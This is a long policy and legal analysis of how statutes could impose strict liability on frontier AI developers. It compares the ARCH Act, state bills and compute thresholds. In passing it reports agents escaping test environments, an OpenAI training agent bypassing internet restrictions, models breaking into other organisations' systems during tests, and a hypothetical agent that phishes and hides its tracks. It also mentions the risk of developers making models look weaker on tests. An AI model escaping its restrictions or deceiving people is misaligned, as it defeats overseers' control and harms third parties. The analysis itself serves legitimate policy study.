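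Porcaro's argument in Tech Policy Press is about models that can break into computer systems, but the rule he proposes is broader. It might make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable for harm from "testing or using an AI model". Taken literally, that wording covers a student who uses a chatbot to write a letter. He also admits that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, so they would have to extend the rule to cover data theft and financial loss. Limiting the rule to models with advanced hacking ability would fit his reasons better, as would listing the harms it covers.

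The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill (2026) names the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model and makes the developer liable for catastrophic harm.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) instead defines liability by the event. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", and the criteria might include the size of the loss, the kind of threat or the technical failure. The proposal is modelled on nuclear power. Henson explains that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, operators have to waive their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so victims need to prove only causation and damages. An event is often easier to recognize than a dangerous capability, but the drafter still has to say who pays. The proposal makes developers exclusively liable, so victims could not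 sue anyone else.

### Where a dangerous capability begins

Broad strict liability for misuse would lead to odd results. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and another that makes e-mail so efficient that a criminal can send malware to many more computers. He thinks virtually no court would hold the developer liable in either case merely for releasing the model.

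Defenders of strict liability could respond by covering only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that the ability to design or synthesize new pathogens autonomously would plausibly count and that efficient e-mail would not. But he objects that many capabilities lie between these two, with no obvious place to draw the line. For example, one model might be able to carry out a multi-step attack on critical infrastructure on its own and cause thousands of deaths. Another might only be able to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and a third might find them only in simple code.

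The law often draws lines through gradual differences, and a legislature could draw this one with a test. Strict liability might cover a model that completes a specified attack from start to finish, without human help, on a realistic copy of a protected network. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers would know it in advance. They would also have a reason to stop just short of it, or to test in ways that make a model look weaker than it is, so an independent body should probably run the test. A court without a statute couldn't set such a test in advance. It would have to place each capability on the scale after an accident, and Ramakrishnan's objection seems right in that situation.

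He adds that any sensible line will depend on how much risk a capability creates and how strong the reasons for releasing it are. Both already matter in negligence law. Under the activity rule, however, a judge or legislature weighs them once for everyone who carries on the activity, whereas a negligence jury examines what one defendant knew and did.

Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability makes developers withhold useful capabilities applies here too. A developer that has to pay for every attack will make its model refuse too many requests for code that an attacker could also use. Weil would use grants, tax credits and prizes to reward AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't help, because even a heavily subsidized developer saves money by refusing risky requests. Only a subsidy for providing particular capabilities in particular circumstances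 would change that, and he doubts that anyone could administer it.

This argument is persuasive for writing code, where most requests are harmless and many people benefit. It is weaker for designing pathogens, because few people have a good reason to do that and a developer can give those people access individually. The case for a capability-based rule is therefore stronger for some capabilities than for others, which is a reason for a statute to name one or two capabilities and leave the rest to negligence.

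### When the capability is no longer rare

Ramakrishnan also objects that building highly dangerous models will stop being uncommon as more developers learn to do it. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which had powerful hacking abilities, was "not a special model". Clark said that other companies would soon have equally capable models, and that open models from China would have the same abilities within a year and a half.

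More developers don't necessarily make an activity one of common usage, though. Many firms carry out blasting, yet it remains the textbook case of an uncommon activity. Several hundred developers would still be few compared with the number of people who drive. Clark's prediction is a greater problem for descriptions that cover running a model. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and running a model with strong hacking skills could become ordinary office work while training one from scratch remained rare. A drafter who expects this could cover training or release and leave out use.

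Another option is a relative definition, such as "a model better at attacking networks than any model whose weights are already public". The cut-off would rise as capabilities spread, so the covered activity would always be rare. But the rule would stop covering a dangerous capability once public models matched it, even if it could still kill people. That may be tolerable for hacking tools, because defenders can use the same models to repair their software. It is much harder to accept for pathogens, because making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than making and distributing a software patch.

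A legislature can also provide that common usage doesn't matter, much as Henson proposes. This removes the doctrinal obstacle, but the balance of risks and benefits may have changed too. Ramakrishnan thinks that once capable hacking models are widespread, publishing one more might help defenders more than attackers, though he calls the overall effect of AI on attack and defence an open empirical question. If he is right, a rule from 2026 could later discourage releases that make people safer.

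### Descriptions that assume the answer

A narrow description of an activity may assume what it is supposed to prove, because any activity looks abnormally dangerous if its description includes the accident. Driving, for example, is in common usage, but "driving into cyclists" is rare and always dangerous. Describing an activity as "releasing a model that helps a terrorist" likewise includes the harm.

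Weil's description, "unpredictable and uncontrollable", already settles one of the questions the judge is supposed to ask, because reasonable care can't make a system safe if nobody can control it. A developer would reply that its model is controllable, and the parties would argue about the definition instead of the risk that remains despite reasonable care. "Able to design pathogens" is better, because evaluators can test a model for that ability before anyone gets hurt, and the court can still ask whether careful screening and security would remove the danger.

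A broad description can also assume the point in dispute. A defendant who calls the activity "software development" assumes that the model resembles other software in every way that matters.

### A procedure for choosing the description

A drafter could go about it in the following order. Take a legislator who is worried about AI agents that break into hospital networks.

1. **Start with the harm.** Here it is injury to patients when an agent disables equipment. This choice also limits what plaintiffs can recover for.
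2. **Choose a verb and a person.** "Cyber-capable AI" is a thing, like acrylonitrile. "Releasing" such a model makes the developer liable, and "running" it makes the deployer liable, or the developer during its own tests.
3. **Add the features that create the risk, if someone can check them before an accident.** "Able to break into a protected network without human direction" passes, provided there is an agreed test. "Uncontrollable" does not.
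4. **Try the description on harmless conduct.** If it covers the programming teacher or the treadmill, it is too broad. If it fits only one company's accident, it is too narrow.
5. **Weigh the risks and benefits of that same activity.** The benefits of an agent that can attack networks include finding weaknesses before criminals do. They don't include everything that AI does for medicine.
6. **Say what happens when the capability spreads.** The statute can set a review date, use a relative cut-off or declare common usage irrelevant.

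The legislator might define the activity as "running, on a computer connected to the internet, an AI agent able to break into protected networks without human direction". The words about the internet are meant to spare developers who test their agents in isolation. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test environment, and a developer in that position would argue that it had never connected them to the internet. It would be safer to leave those words out. Developers would still have nothing to pay for an agent that stays inside its test environment, because it won't injure any patients.

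## How existing bills word the covered activity

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill published in July 2026. It sets out a complete strict liability rule that legislators could start from, but has no legal force unless a state passes it. A recommendation to the US Senate and bills in Rhode Island and New York define liability quite differently, and none of them appears to have become law.

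### The main rule of the ARCH Act

Section 5(a) declares the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model by a frontier developer to be an abnormally dangerous activity under the state's common law. A judge would no longer have to weigh the six factors in section 520 of the Restatement, because the legislature would in effect have weighed them by finding that the risk is grave, that reasonable care can't eliminate it, and that only a few companies carry on the activity.

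Section 5(b) then makes a frontier developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. Any one of these is enough:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose disruption would be debilitating for the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

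The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over twelve months, across all of one developer's models. The first threshold is therefore easier to reach than it looks, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate suicides in a year. But each family would have to prove that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in addition to their relative's. If the total was 99, no family could recover on this ground, though all of them could still sue for negligence or products liability, which the Act preserves.

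The declaration in section 5(a) has no thresholds. Someone who lost one relative might therefore ignore section 5(b) and bring a common-law claim, arguing that the legislature has declared the activity abnormally dangerous for all purposes. The developer would reply that this reading would make the thresholds pointless, and a court would probably agree. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, describes the activity as ultra-hazardous only when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm. Adding "for the purposes of this Act" to section 5(a) would give the bill the same meaning.

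### A compute test for the company and a capability test for the model

The bill defines a frontier developer as a person that has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets, presumably so that each legislature can choose its own. Companies under common control with the developer also count if the control includes day-to-day authority over building or releasing models, but passive investors and lenders don't.

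Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, as in the institute's product liability bill, and must also be capable of harm on the catastrophic scale. The definition doesn't mention compute, but the institute's summary describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose a large company trains one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later a much smaller one, with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is very good at biology. The Act covers the smaller model if it can cause a catastrophe. A start-up that trains an equally capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and has never done a larger training run, is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under the Act, even though its model is just as dangerous to the public.

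If the aim is to target companies that can afford to pay, a test of revenue or assets would be more direct. A start-up with little to lose may also need the extra incentive more than a large company does. Applying the compute test to the model, as in the summary, would treat the two small models alike, but it would exclude both. In an earlier recommendation on the Senate's plans for AI, the Future of Life Institute proposed a middle tier, in which courts would presume negligence for harm from advanced systems just below the strict liability threshold. The ARCH Act has no middle tier, so the start-up's victims would have to rely on existing law.

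The capability test will rarely decide a lawsuit, because a model that has caused a catastrophe was plainly capable of causing one. The test is much harder to apply before an accident. The bill doesn't specify an evaluation or who should conduct it, so a developer with a borderline model can't be sure whether it needs to insure against this liability.

The bill also uses a third term, "high-capability AI model", without defining it. The numbered definitions jump from 3 to 5, so the drafters may have deleted one. The term appears in the exclusion for single-task models, in the rule on open weights and in most of the exemptions. A court would probably read it as another name for a frontier model, but a developer sued over published weights could argue that a different term must mean something different. The drafter could easily prevent that argument by using "frontier AI model" throughout.

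### Internal use, storage and theft

Section 5(a) doesn't mention running a model inside the company or storing its weights. It also joins development, training and release with "and", so a developer could argue that the activity isn't complete until release. If an unreleased agent escaped from a test and shut down a regional power grid, the developer would say that section 5(b) only states the consequences of the activity in section 5(a), and that it had not yet carried on that activity.

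The power company would point to section 5(b), which covers "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model and doesn't mention release. It could add that the Act applies whenever harm occurs in the state, even if the model was never available there, and that section 4 rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The power company has the better argument, and a similar one would help people harmed by someone who stole the weights. But a drafter who wants to cover these cases should write "development, training, storage, use or release" so that the question isn't left to a court.

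### The chain of development and the exemptions

If several companies worked on a model that causes a catastrophe, the Act makes all frontier developers in the "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes the developer of the base model, any developer that materially fine-tuned it or enhanced its capabilities, and any developer that released the weights. It excludes contributions so remote that no reasonable jury could treat them as a proximate cause. A developer that pays the victims can recover part of the money from the others, depending on how much each contributed to the harm.

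The Act can hold only frontier developers liable. If a small firm strips the safeguards from a published model and a customer uses the modified model to poison a city's water, the Act makes the original developer liable but not the small firm.

A special rule makes a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The general rule in section 5(b) doesn't require foreseeability. A developer that publishes weights may therefore have a foreseeability defence that a developer offering only an API lacks, unless courts let victims rely on the general rule in both cases.

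Section 6 exempts everyone outside the chain, including deployers, companies that build the model into their products, resellers, cloud providers, users, suppliers of tools and data, and accredited universities. The exemption doesn't apply to a company that is itself a developer in the chain or is under common control with one. Naming universities therefore achieves little, because a university that has never trained a model above the threshold isn't a frontier developer anyway, and one that trained the harmful model isn't exempt.

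Exempt parties can still be liable under other law, such as negligence. The Act also voids any contract in which a deployer or other outsider promises to cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act. Without this rule, a developer with enough bargaining power could make its business customers pay.

The enforcement section is less carefully worded. The state attorney general can seek up to $5 million per "violation", with no cap if critical infrastructure is involved. But section 5 only determines who pays after a catastrophe. It doesn't forbid any conduct, so a court would have to decide whether the violation is the release, the accident or each injury.

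### Other proposals for strict liability

Arnold's *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) presented the recommendations of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation. In Rhode Island, Representative Lauren Carson and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored companion bills in 2025, and Carson introduced a revised version in 2026. New York's bill, A8833, is the work of Assembly member Alex Bores, according to Smith & Moses' *Establishes understanding artificial intelligence responsibility act*.

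| Proposal | Trigger | Defendants | Harm covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Frontier developers in the chain of development | Harm above the thresholds | Model bill, July 2026 |
| Legal Priorities Project | Attacks on critical infrastructure; use of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; models acting on their own | Developers and some deployers | Harm from those events, with no minimum | Recommendation, November 2023 |
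| Rhode Island H 5224 and S 358 | Conduct by the model that would be a tort or crime if a person did it, and that no user or modifier intended or could have anticipated | Developers of models above compute and cost thresholds | Injuries to non-users, except defamation | Introduced in 2025; not enacted |
| Rhode Island H 8052 | Similar conduct, if no user or modifier was at fault | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model | Injuries to anyone, except defamation | Introduced in February 2026; no recorded passage |
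| New York A8833 | Certain injuries from a covered model | The party that first trained the model | Injuries to non-users, except defamation | Introduced in June 2025; in committee in January 2026 |

Arnold's main recommendation, like the proposal on "Critical AI Occurrences", bases liability on the event. Congress would hold developers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from weapons of mass destruction, whether the attacker used the model through an API or ran a downloaded copy. Congress would also hold "some deployers" liable, and a drafter would have to specify which ones.

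This recommendation expressly covers deliberate misuse. Arnold warned that courts may treat an attacker's crime as an intervening cause, which breaks the causal chain and frees the developer from liability. The ARCH Act doesn't clearly prevent that. Its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, but a developer could argue that the terrorist rather than the model caused the deaths. A sentence stating that a third party's crime is no defence would remove that argument.

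Arnold also asked Congress to consider strict liability for malicious use of stolen or openly published weights, or else a duty to keep weights secure. Covering theft alone would let a developer escape liability by publishing its weights. Congress could soften the rule with a safe harbour or limit it to the largest developers.

A further recommendation concerns models that act on their own, for instance by copying themselves out of the developer's systems or altering themselves. Arnold's list also includes "self-directed goal-seeking", which might describe any agent that plans its own steps, so a statute would need a more precise term.

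### Rhode Island's test of the model's conduct

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) covers anything a model does that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it. The developer is liable if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. This applies however careful the developer was, but the developer has a defence if the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The bill doesn't declare any activity abnormally dangerous. The nearest familiar rule is an employer's liability for torts that employees commit at work.

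Gabriel Weil, who helped design the Senate version, imagines in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing e-mails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims may be unable to prove that the developer was negligent. Under the bill, the developer would be liable because the user and anyone who modified the agent were innocent. The agent's lack of a mind would not be a defence. If a jury would infer intent from the same behaviour in a person, it would presume intent here too, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

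Because the bill does not specify a stage, it can cover an agent that escapes from an internal test and damages a stranger's network. But if the developer is also the model's user during the test, strict liability oddly does not apply when the developer could reasonably have anticipated the escape, because one of its conditions is not met. The stranger then has to sue for negligence.

The Rhode Island bill doesn't cover deliberate misuse, such as a criminal asking a model for help with an attack, because the user intends the harm. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) quotes Gu as saying that the bill "narrowly focuses on accidental harms". A legislature worried about deliberate attacks with pathogens would need another rule.

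Unlike the ARCH Act, the 2025 bill applies its compute test to the model. A covered model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version counts as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A version below that threshold can count as a derivative of the original, but only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million. A version that cost $5 million to fine-tune fits neither definition, unless the modifier also combined the copy with other software. Anyone who borrows this text should use the same cost figure in both places.

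New York's bill uses much of the same language, but its definition of a developer, in the text published by the New York State Senate, mentions only the party that first trained a covered model. Rhode Island's 2025 definition also includes a party that fine-tunes above the threshold.

### What Rhode Island changed in 2026

The Senate version of the 2025 bill stopped in committee, which recommended holding it for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) keeps the same structure but drops the compute and cost thresholds and covers injured users as well as bystanders. It counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model as a developer. LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no step after the bill's introduction.

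The bill still uses the term "covered model" in its definition of fine-tuning and in its defences, but no longer defines it. Two students who fine-tune a small model for medical billing could therefore be liable and then face an argument that the defences apply only to "covered" models.

TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected that the definition of a developer was far too broad and would discourage the release of open models. That criticism is fair, and restoring a threshold would address much of it. TechNet's claim that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety is weaker, because a developer that pays for every injury saves money whenever it prevents one. This is Weil's main argument for strict liability.

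The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that whoever controls a step in a model's development should be responsible for that step. This works when somebody handled a step badly. In Weil's phishing example, perhaps nobody did, in which case the victims would bear the loss.

Neither group mentioned how much the new defences could help developers. In 2025 the defences applied only to the new strict liability, but in 2026 they became "absolute" and extend to liability under the common law and existing statutes. A developer could defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its model had performed as well as a careful human, even if the developer had skipped its own safety tests. The bill could therefore take away a claim that injured people already have, though its sponsors may not have intended this.

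### Bills based on fault or defect

Like the AI LEAD Act in Congress, bills introduced in Vermont and Maryland in 2026 use products liability. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which specifies the conduct it covers but requires fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The same month, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

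By contrast, under the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* bill, a frontier developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not through carelessness alone. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May 2026.

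## Training above a compute threshold

Training is the earliest stage at which a legislature could impose strict liability. A statute might make anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than a stated amount of compute strictly liable for serious harm the model causes, no matter who is running it when the harm occurs. The ARCH Act contains a compute threshold, but uses it to identify companies rather than models.

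### Why a drafter might choose training

Few companies can train at this scale. Ramakrishnan describes the frontier as dominated by a handful, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Strict liability for training is therefore easier to defend against the common-usage objection than strict liability for running a model, which thousands of businesses do.

A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training, because it has to rent or buy the machines. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, a state agency recommends updates to the law's definitions every year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the agency must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does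 well by these standards, though outsiders would need the developer's records to verify the amount used.

The main attraction of basing liability on training is that the company that trained the original model remains the defendant even if it publishes the weights, thieves copy them, or strangers alter them. A developer therefore couldn't escape liability by letting the model out of its control.

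Weil's main argument for strict liability is that developers prevent more harm when they have to pay for it. This applies well at this stage, because a developer still planning a training run can choose a smaller model or a safer method. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that the risks begin during development, since a model could escape or someone could steal it before it has any customers. The paper proposes better safety documentation and a wider duty of care, which a legislature could adopt without strict liability.

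### The gap between training and injury

A trained model injures nobody until someone runs, publishes or steals it, so injury usually depends on a later choice, often by someone other than the developer. The Oregon Supreme Court refused to treat making a working handgun as abnormally dangerous for much the same reason. In a state without a statute, a developer could argue that it had only made the model, and it would probably win.

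Under the "all actors" test in section 20, the developer can also argue that the danger lies in storage and deployment rather than in training, if care in those later steps would prevent most of the harm.

Despite both arguments, a legislature could still name training as the covered activity, simply as a convenient way to identify who pays. A developer that trained a model and kept it secure would owe nothing.

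The statute would still have to specify which later harms count. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it publishes a model and terrorists use a modified version to build a bioweapon. He doesn't think Meta could plausibly be liable if Chinese companies learn from the published model and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Both harms can be traced to Meta's training run. A statute covering "harm resulting from training" would leave courts to decide which of them count, whereas one covering "harm caused by operating the trained model, or a copy or modified version of it" would exclude harm from OpenAI's separate system.

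Basing liability on training can also make the wrong company liable. A developer could go bankrupt, and another company could buy its finished model and publish the weights. Because the buyer did not train the model, victims would have a claim only against the bankrupt developer, unless the statute treated the buyer as the developer.

### Counting the compute

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate training compute. One starts with the hardware:

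C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. In the Commission's example, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50 per cent utilisation, 25,000 of these chips would take about 94 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

The other method starts with the model:

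C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (mostly the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula works well for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It works less well for reinforcement learning, because generating the attempts that the model learns from also takes compute.

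The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold. This margin of error may be tolerable in a regulatory filing, but in a lawsuit over a thousand deaths, both sides would hire experts to argue about it. A liability statute should specify the counting method and put the burden of proof on the developer, because it has the logs.

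The parties could also disagree about which operations to count. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of separate reward models.

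A count of a model's training compute can also leave out the training of its "parent" in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. Suppose a developer trains a parent with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it to teach a small model with another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model falls below every threshold in this section but may have inherited much of the parent's skill at biology or hacking. The ARCH Act could still cover the small model because of the company's earlier run, but a statute that counts only each model's own compute could miss it.

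### 10²⁵ in Europe, 10²⁶ in California and New York

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The same | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| What counts | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer | The same | Cumulative compute for activities meant to enhance the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning |
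| Effect of crossing it | A general-purpose model becomes a "frontier model" | The same | The law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones; the provider can contest this |
| Models below it | Outside the definition | Outside the definition | The Commission can designate them individually |
| Updating | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, the first due by January 2027 | Yearly reports with any recommended changes, from 2028 | The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary |

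New York copied California's definition almost word for word. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or postpone them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

None of these laws makes developers strictly liable. They require safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and similar measures. New York's law creates no private right to sue for violations and leaves existing remedies intact. Both state legislatures declared that public safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". A developer could quote that phrase to argue that the legislature had negligence in mind, though a plaintiff would answer that New York expressly preserved other law.

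The two state laws use the compute figure to decide which models and companies they cover, and define catastrophic risk in terms of the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Adopting their 10²⁶ figure is therefore not a reason to make training the covered activity, since the same figure could just as well limit a rule on release or internal use.

### How a threshold goes out of date

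Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

| Yearly improvement | After one year | After two years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 15 months |
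| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | About 10 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a developer could reproduce a dangerous capability first reached at the American threshold with just over a tenth of that compute two years later. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, the same model would also be well below the European threshold.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. A 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, covering language models released up to 2023, put it at about a factor of three a year. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) found somewhat faster progress. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a rough analysis with estimates ranging from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 a year. Scher measured how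 quickly newer models catch up with abilities that others have already reached, and he included gains from post-training. The catch-up rate is the one that matters for a legal threshold, but he warned that his analysis might contain major mistakes. Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed compute threshold obsolete within a few years.

Some ways of improving a model add little or nothing to its training compute total. Fine-tuning can add a specialised skill while barely changing the total. A model can also often solve harder problems if its user lets it work for longer, or runs many copies and picks the best answer. A total that covers only training excludes this inference compute, the arithmetic used to run a model. Two copies of the same weights can therefore differ considerably in what they can do, depending on how much compute their users give them and which tools they connect.

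A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because ordinary models pass it as chips get faster and companies get richer. A California Legislature analysis, written while SB 53 was pending, quoted a description of companies at the 10²⁶ level as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass Europe's 10²⁵ threshold within months. If a threshold covers dozens of unremarkable models, it is harder to argue that everyone above it is doing something abnormally dangerous.

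A legislature must decide what a compute threshold is for before it can tell whether to raise or lower it. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should rise as those models grow. If the aim is to cover any model that can help design a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training a model with that ability takes less compute. California's yearly review is supposed to keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which will usually mean raising the threshold. The EU also compares models with the most advanced ones. Yet the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. A strict liability statute concerned with a particular danger shouldn't simply adopt the figure these reviews produce.

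### When training reaches the outside world

The argument that training hurts nobody was stronger when training meant only pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code, open websites or send messages. If its restrictions fail, it can affect other people's computers before the developer has finished training it.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run. Sending questions to a chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone, so the incident is a weak basis for a damages claim. But an agent with the same access might have disabled a hospital's network, and any resulting injury would have come directly from training, without a customer or thief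 using the model.

OpenAI also said that it would pause other training, evaluation and everyday running of its most capable models wherever they used tools. A legislature could similarly base liability on tool use and cover "training a model with access to external systems". This would fit the danger better than a rule on all large training runs, but the developer would no longer be liable as the trainer when someone misused a model that had never used tools during training.

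A compute threshold creates another problem, because a model may cause harm before its training run reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the model damages a power grid after 4 × 10²⁵. If the statute covers only a model that "was trained" above 10²⁶, the developer would argue that no such model existed yet. SB 53 largely avoids this problem for companies, since its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use the required compute. A liability statute should define covered models the same way and let a court infer the intended total from internal plans and contracts for computing power.

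### Adjusting, testing and combining

A legislature can keep a compute threshold current by letting an agency change it. An earlier version of California's SB 53 gave the Attorney General the power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. The final version replaced that power with recommendations to the legislature, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025).

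The European Commission can update the EU's compute threshold and, according to its *General FAQ*, must do so when technology requires it. But it has been slow to act. Its research arm published a study on compute thresholds in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), and reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

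The statute could avoid the delay by using a formula, such as dividing the threshold by three every year. Companies could plan for that, but after five years the threshold would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the Commission's estimate for training one existing language model with only a billion parameters. By then, so many people might be training models above the threshold that the activity would no longer be uncommon.

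However the threshold is set, a liability law must specify which date's threshold applies to a model, a rule that a reporting law can mostly do without. A developer might train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP while the threshold is 10²⁶, and the threshold might then drop to 10²⁵ before the model kills someone. Applying the threshold in force when training began is fairer to the developer, which could not have known about the change, but it permanently exempts every older model below the original threshold.

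Capability tests measure a model's danger more directly than training compute does. The EU's criteria for designating models include benchmark results and autonomy, but also the number of parameters and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear when these criteria would lead the Commission to designate a model. The number of business users is particularly unhelpful for tort law, since a model that can design pathogens is just as dangerous with few users.

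A capability test also gives developers a reason not to examine their own models too closely. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. The problem would be worse if a positive test result itself triggered strict liability. A compute threshold has an advantage here because skipping a safety test doesn't reduce the amount of compute a developer has used.

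At least two bills have combined a compute threshold with a minimum training cost. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 had a similar two-part test, according to National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), but the final version dropped the cost requirement. A cost floor keeps the law from spreading to ordinary developers as computing gets cheaper. But it worsens the opposite problem, in which the law comes to miss dangerous models over time. If cloud prices halve, a training run that used to cost $150 million costs $75 million and is no longer covered,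 though the resulting model is no less dangerous.

For strict liability, it makes more sense to join the compute and capability tests with "or". The statute could presume that a general-purpose model above the compute threshold is covered, and let the developer rebut this with an independent evaluation before any accident. It could also cover a smaller model once an independent body found that the model had a named capability, such as designing a pathogen. So that developers of smaller models know whether they are covered, the statute might make them strictly liable only for harm that occurs after they receive the finding. A developer that had not published the weights could then restrict access or withdraw the model, but one that had already published them could not, and would probably object to paying for a risk it could no longer control.

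## Internal deployment and testing before release

Before releasing a model to the public, a developer uses it internally and tests it, sometimes with an outside evaluator. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during such tests. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for such harm by writing a statute that covers internal deployment.

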